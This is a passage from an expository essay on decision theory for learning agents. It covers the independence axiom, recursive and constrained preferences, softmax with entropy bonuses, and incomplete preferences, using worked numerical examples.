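- Only outcomes and their probabilities matter. If two trees offer the same lotteries over final outcomes, the agent chooses the same lotteries in both.
- At any point in a tree, the agent behaves as it would if the tree began there.

Under the third premise, the woman takes the 3,000 dollars if she reaches the choice, so the whole game gives her a 25 percent chance of 3,000 dollars. By the second premise, she must then choose that lottery when she is offered the same two lotteries directly, which contradicts her second preference. The same argument with any lotteries L and M in place of the two amounts, and any lottery N in place of winning nothing, gives the independence axiom. Hammond showed that his premises also imply a complete and transitive ranking, so adding continuity leads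 to expected utility.

The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that the third premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. For someone who violates independence, the value of one branch of a lottery can depend on the others, so cutting off the branches that did not occur changes what she is choosing between. In Machina's view, she should keep counting the 75 percent risk that she has already borne. When she chooses, she still compares a 25 percent chance of 3,000 with a 20 percent chance of 4,000, and gambles as planned. She never reverses her decisions, so nobody can profit by selling her a commitment and then buying it back.

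Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Suppose the coin favors her daughter. If the mother ignored the toss, she would again prefer to toss a coin, and she would keep tossing forever. She gives her daughter the treat because her son has had his chance. The robot nurse that scored plans by the smaller of two patients' expected hours of care would likewise have to take into account the chances each patient had already had in order to stop tossing coins.

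The mother's reason concerns something that could have happened but did not, whereas memorylessness concerns dependence on events that did happen. Even an agent that remembers its whole trajectory may not know which risks it ran. If the game had continued with probability 99 percent instead of 25, the woman would reach the choice with the same past, but Machina's rule would have her compare a 99 percent chance of 3,000 dollars with a 79.2 percent chance of 4,000. She might well then take the certain 3,000 dollars.

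This makes planning harder. Dynamic programming finds the best choice at each point regardless of how the agent got there, but Machina's agent has to keep track of the probabilities of all the branches that did not occur. It is also unclear how far back the agent should track them, since a person has already lived through many risks by the time she makes any decision.

Bowling and colleagues agree with Hammond on this point. Their sequential consistency axiom requires an agent to rank two continuations of a history the same way whether that history is certain or one of several possibilities. Independence implies this axiom if the history has a positive probability. They consider sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence.

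The mother's case is the best argument against independence, but a defender can answer that "my son lost a fair toss" and "my son never had a chance" are different outcomes. If the outcomes are described to include this difference, her preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. This answer has the same weakness as adding the whole past to the state, because almost any choice can be made to satisfy the axioms if outcomes are described in enough detail. It also hardly helps to reconcile independence with the choices of the woman with the 3,000 dollars, who would have to care that she had escaped an earlier chance of getting nothing.

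### Caring when uncertainty is resolved

One can keep Hammond's third premise and reject the second instead. In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus studied agents who care when they receive information, as an agent does if it discounts the certain equivalent of the future at each step. Reducing a compound lottery to a single stage erases differences in timing, so Kreps and Porteus do not assume that the agent is indifferent between the compound lottery and the reduced one. They apply independence separately to the lotteries resolved at each date.

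Let c be consumption in the current period and V′ the value of what follows, which may be uncertain. Their recursion is

V = W(c, E[V′]),

where W increases with its second argument. The value is still linear in the probabilities of events resolved now, but W can bend the expected value of events resolved later. If W is convex in E[V′], the agent prefers early resolution, and if W is concave, it prefers late resolution. The agent never cares about timing only if W is a straight line in E[V′], which gives V = r(c) + m(c)E[V′]. This is the reward and multiplier that memorylessness produced earlier. In that derivation, lotteries were always reduced to one stage, and this is what kept the recursion affine.

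Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed the most widely used special case in 1989:

V = [(1−γ)c^ρ + γ(E[V′^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ).

Both ρ and α are nonzero and at most 1. A lower ρ makes the agent more averse to uneven consumption over time, and a lower α makes it more averse to risk. When α = ρ, the formula ranks plans by the expected discounted sum of c^ρ, so a single function has to describe both attitudes.

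For example, let γ = ½, ρ = ½ and α = −1. An agent consumes 64 in the first period, and a fair coin determines whether it consumes 100 or 16 in the second. In the last period, value equals consumption.

If the toss comes before the first period, the agent learns which of two certain streams it will get. These streams are worth (½√64 + ½√100)² = 81 and (½√64 + ½√16)² = 36. With α = −1, the certain equivalent of an even chance of 81 or 36 is 1/(½ × 1/81 + ½ × 1/36) ≈ 49.85.

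If the toss comes after the first period, the agent replaces the even chance of 100 or 16 with its certainty equivalent, about 27.59. The plan is then worth (½√64 + ½√27.59)² ≈ 43.91.

| Attitude to risk | Toss before the first period | Toss after the first period |
|---|---|---|
| α = ½, the same as ρ | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| α = −1 | 49.85 | 43.91 |

Multiplying all consumption by a factor multiplies the value by the same factor. The more cautious agent would therefore give up almost 12 percent of its consumption in both periods to have the coin tossed early, even though it cannot act on the information.

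This can lead to choices that are hard to defend. Suppose the plan with the late toss offered 5 percent more consumption in both periods. Its value would rise to 1.05 × 43.91 ≈ 46.1, still below that of the early toss, so the agent would choose the early toss and end up with less whichever way the coin landed. Haskell notes a result by Bommier and colleagues that ruling out such choices greatly restricts how a recursive agent can evaluate risk.

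The preference for early news may be reasonable if waiting is unpleasant or if the agent could use the information to plan. But one could model the worry or the planning explicitly, and the preference might then follow from expected utility.

With α = −1, the agent strictly prefers an early toss of a fair coin to a late one. If we add only the time when the agent sees the coin to the trajectories, no utility function over them can represent this preference by its expected value. If the coin is certain to land heads, or certain to land tails, there is nothing to learn, so the agent is indifferent between an early and a late toss. Substitution, which follows from independence, would then make it indifferent for a fair coin as well.

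Dynamic programming still works for such agents because W is increasing. A plan that is better from tomorrow onward is also better today, and the branches that did not occur do not affect the choice. Haskell's recursive preferences have the same two parts, one that reduces tomorrow's uncertain utilities to a single number and one that combines this number with consumption today. He allows both to depend on the agent's history.

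### Limits on expected totals

Designers often find it easier to set limits than to decide how to trade one objective off against another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes a constrained Markov decision process as one with several reward functions. One defines the objective, and the others restrict which policies the agent may use.

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a constrained objective violates both independence and continuity. An agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. It maximizes the expected total of one reward, subject to the constraint that the expected total of a second reward is at least zero. The agent prefers any lottery that meets the constraint to any that does not.

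| Choices | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has expected totals of 0.5 and 0, so it meets the condition. B has totals of 1 and −1, so it doesn't, and A is better. Now mix each of them equally with RR:

- ½A + ½RR has expected totals of 0.25 and 0.5.
- ½B + ½RR has expected totals of 0.5 and 0.

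Both mixtures meet the condition and the second has more of the first reward, so the preference reverses. The extra second reward in RR makes up for the shortfall in B.

To show that continuity fails, we need three lotteries where no mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The published example uses RR as the worst lottery and calls it infeasible, but RR meets the condition according to the table, so we use LL instead. A is better than an even chance of LR or RR, which has expected totals of 0 and 0, and this middle lottery is better than LL. Any mixture of A and LL that gives LL a positive probability breaks the condition, so it is worse than the middle lottery. If LL has zero probability, the mixture is just A, which is better than the middle lottery.

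The best policy here also has to randomize. The agent can go right and then toss a coin, which gives it 0.5 of the first reward and exactly meets the condition. No deterministic policy that meets the condition gets more than 0. The need to randomize itself violates independence, because under the VNM axioms a mixture is never better than all of its parts.

Bowling and colleagues credit Szepesvári with showing that a single combined reward cannot solve constrained problems in general. In this example, suppose we replace the limit by adding λ times the second reward to the first. RL is then worth 1 − λ and RR is worth λ. If λ is below ½, the agent always chooses RL or LL and breaks the condition. If λ is above ½, it always chooses RR. At λ = ½ all three are worth the same, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is always choosing RL, which breaks the condition.

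Shakerinava and colleagues add that the best stationary policy can depend on where the process might have started. Suppose a dispatcher sends a taxi on a flat or a hilly route with equal probability, and the expected battery charge afterward must be at least a target level. The flat route leaves the battery one unit above the target. On the hilly route, the taxi can drive fast, which earns an extra fare but leaves the battery one unit below the target, or drive slowly, which leaves it on target.

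Before the route is known, the best plan is to drive fast if it turns out to be hilly, because the taxi's expected charge is then exactly on target. But if the taxi always started on the hilly route, driving fast would break the limit. The best action on the hilly route therefore depends on whether the dispatcher could have sent the taxi elsewhere, so the objective violates sequential consistency.

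This makes sense if the limit is a shared budget, such as the electricity for a fleet of taxis. It is harder to justify if the limit is on the risk of a crash, because the fact that the taxi could have taken a flat route doesn't make passengers on the hilly one any safer.

### Variance penalties and concave utilities

The agent described earlier receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. It values a plan at the expected total minus four times the variance, so its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received. No Markov reward leads to this plan. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to temporal γ-indifference.

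However, we have already seen this agent violate independence, and the same reversal occurs with one-step lotteries, which have no earlier transition for temporal γ-indifference to apply to. The reversal occurs because the variance of a total X is E[X²] − (E[X])², whose second term squares an expected value and so is not linear in probability.

Temporal γ-indifference also fails, because no single discount factor γ satisfies it for both certain futures and gambles. When a transition with a reward of 1 comes before two futures whose totals are certain, the axiom holds if γ² + 16γ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.062, whatever the two totals are. When the futures are gambles with the same expected total but different variances, the axiom holds only if γ = 1.

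An agent that maximizes the expected value of −(X − 1)², a concave function of its total X, wants the total to be as close to 1 as possible. In this process it also chooses the opposite of what it received, which takes one bit of memory. But it satisfies all four VNM axioms, because it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a function. It violates only temporal γ-indifference, so the diagnosis by Bowling and colleagues fits it exactly.

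The two agents behave differently if the first reward is certain to be 1. The concave agent still chooses 0 because it cares about the total it has accumulated. The variance-penalizing agent now chooses 1 because a certain total of 2 has no variance. It chose 0 in the earlier case to offset the possibility of receiving 0 instead of 1 as the first reward.

Recording the first reward is therefore enough for the concave agent in every process of this kind, but for the variance-penalizing agent it is enough only as long as the probabilities stay the same. The variance-penalizing agent will also be tempted to change its plan once it has received 1, because it could then choose another 1 and have a certain total of 2. It sticks to its plan only if, like Machina's mother, it still takes into account outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

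### How much independence an optimal policy needs

An agent can violate independence and still have a policy that is best in every situation. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, show that half of the axiom is sufficient. They require that if B is at least as good as A, then for every lottery C and probability p between 0 and 1,

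pB + (1−p)C ≿ pA + (1−p)C.

Full independence also requires the converse. Without it, mixing the same lottery into two options can turn a strict preference between them into indifference but cannot reverse it.

In their setting, both the policy and what happens next may depend on the entire history, but the numbers of steps, observations and actions must be finite. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, its lottery over complete trajectories is at least as good as that of any other policy.

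Completeness, transitivity and the one-way version of independence guarantee that some deterministic policy is optimal. The proof works backward from the last step. At each history, it picks the action that leads to the best lottery, given the actions already chosen for later steps. One-way independence implies that replacing each branch of a lottery with one that is at least as good never makes the lottery worse, so the chosen actions together form an optimal policy. A policy is also optimal if the agent can never do better by choosing a different action once and then returning to the policy. This condition generalizes the Bellman equation to agents without a reward function.

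Completeness and transitivity alone are not enough. In one counterexample, an agent decides twice whether to press a button, and a fair coin toss follows each decision. If every trajectory in a lottery begins with the agent not pressing and the coin landing heads, the agent prefers more presses. For any other lottery, it prefers fewer.

At the start, the coin might land tails under any policy, so the best plan is never to press. But once the agent has not pressed and the coin has landed heads, all remaining trajectories begin with those two events, and pressing is now better. No policy is optimal both at the start and after heads. Machina could reply that this definition of optimality ignores the tails that might have occurred, since he rejects the premise that the agent should ignore them.

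The constrained taxi also has no policy that is best from every history, because its preference reverses once it knows its route. In contrast, *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* gives an example of unacceptable risk that satisfies one-way independence but not the full axiom. Suppose a van ranks lotteries with no chance of a crash by expected utility, and all others by −e^q, where q is the probability of a crash. All safe outcomes have utilities above −1.

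If the main road is worth 12 and the river road 10, and both are completely safe, the van prefers the main road. If each has a 1 percent risk of a crash, both score −e^0.01 ≈ −1.01 and the van is indifferent. (The paper allows any constant below all the utilities in place of −1. It must also be negative, because otherwise a higher risk would give a higher score.)

No reward function can represent the van's preferences, even if the reward depends on the whole history, because any expected sum of rewards satisfies full independence. An optimal policy still exists, but the van's ranking is a poor guide when some risk is unavoidable, because a pleasant trip and a miserable one with the same risk rank equally. Under the vector utilities that put safety first, the second entry breaks such ties.

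Colaço Carr and colleagues also consider agents with limited memory. An agent that remembers only certain features of its history can follow an optimal policy exactly when, at each step, some action is optimal for all the possible histories that share those features. The woman in the canteen cannot do so if she remembers only that it is dinnertime, because the right dish depends on which lunch she had.

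### Randomness that the agent controls

Many learning programs deliberately randomize their choices. The most common rule is softmax, also called the Boltzmann policy. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β > 0 determines how strongly the program favors better actions. Programs that use this rule often add a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices.

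The entropy bonus appears to violate independence. Suppose an agent at the square can go to the restaurant, worth 4, or the museum, worth 1. Under softmax with β = 1, the agent goes to the restaurant about 95.3 percent of the time. A lottery with these probabilities has an expected value of 3.86, but with the bonus the agent values being at the square at ln(e⁴ + e) ≈ 4.05. Without the bonus, opening the museum would reduce the value of being at the square from 4 to 3.86, because the agent would sometimes go to the museum.

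In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) resolves the conflict by applying the VNM axioms only to lotteries over prospects in which the policy is deterministic and all randomness comes from the environment. Together with dynamic consistency, these axioms imply the Bellman relation from his earlier work. He then assumes that the relation also holds when the agent randomizes later, so a state's value still enters linearly into the average over next states. These assumptions do not determine how the agent values a state in which it makes a random choice.

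For these choices, Pitis adds the following conditions:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much the value of the choice would fall if that action were removed.
- Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never reduces the value of the choice.

The first two are versions of a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If there are at least three actions, and all discount factors are below 1, Pitis proves that the conditions hold exactly when, for some β > 0, the agent uses softmax and values each state at

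V(s) = (1/β) ln Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a)).

This equals the average value of the actions plus 1/β times the entropy of the policy.

The first condition determines the policy. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of the probabilities of two actions whose values differ by d. If the values of a and b differ by d₁ and those of b and c differ by d₂, the probability ratio for a and c is the product of the other two ratios, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). Since better actions have higher probabilities, ψ is increasing, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials.

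The second condition links these probabilities to values by requiring the total value to be the same regardless of the order in which actions are added to the menu. Pitis shows that removing an action with probability p must then reduce the value of the choice by −(1/β) ln(1 − p). In the example, the museum has a probability of about 0.047, so removing it reduces the value by −ln(0.953) ≈ 0.05, from 4.05 to the restaurant's value of 4.

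Pitis acknowledges that the second condition is a strong assumption and that the result depends heavily on it. He interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose instead of having the outcome imposed, since an agent that chooses can still change its mind. But if the values of the actions already include everything the agent cares about, the option of going to a worse place has no value. The bonus must therefore represent something outside the model, such as the chance that the agent's estimates are wrong.

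The conditions also treat near-duplicates as separate options. Pitis describes a language model with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. Softmax chooses one of the paraphrases about 91 percent of the time. With β = 1, the bonus is ln 11 ≈ 2.40, but it would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if the model had only two distinct responses. Adding paraphrases therefore makes the choice seem more valuable. One remedy is to group similar actions and choose a group first.

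Another problem arises when multipliers can exceed 1. Pitis considers a single state with two actions. The safe one has a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the risky one has a reward of −25 and a multiplier of 2. Always choosing the safe action is best and has a value of 20. But softmax gives every action a positive probability, and if β is below about 0.38, it chooses the risky one often enough that the recursion has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this process, because the agent could repeat an action with a multiplier of 2 forever.

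### Preferences with gaps

An agent's preferences can also satisfy independence without being complete. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, such an agent has a linear utility function that gives the better lottery a higher value whenever the agent has a strict preference. The function also ranks lotteries that the agent cannot compare, so a higher value does not always indicate a strict preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later represented such preferences with a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

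Allowing some futures to be incomparable can restore memorylessness. The household robot violated this axiom when it added Ann's and Ben's utilities. Suppose it instead prefers one future to another only if the first is at least as good for both of them and better for one. An uneventful step halves the difference for Ann and multiplies the difference for Ben by 0.9, but both differences keep their signs, so the robot's ranking stays the same. However, the robot can no longer judge whether three units for Ann are better than one unit for Ben.

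Gaps in the robot's ranking can also lead it to a loss through a series of steps that are each acceptable. It might give up three units for Ann to get one unit for Ben, since it ranks neither above the other. It might then give up that unit to get two units for Ann, for the same reason. Ann is now worse off than at the start, and Ben is no better off. To avoid this, the robot has to remember the options it gave up.
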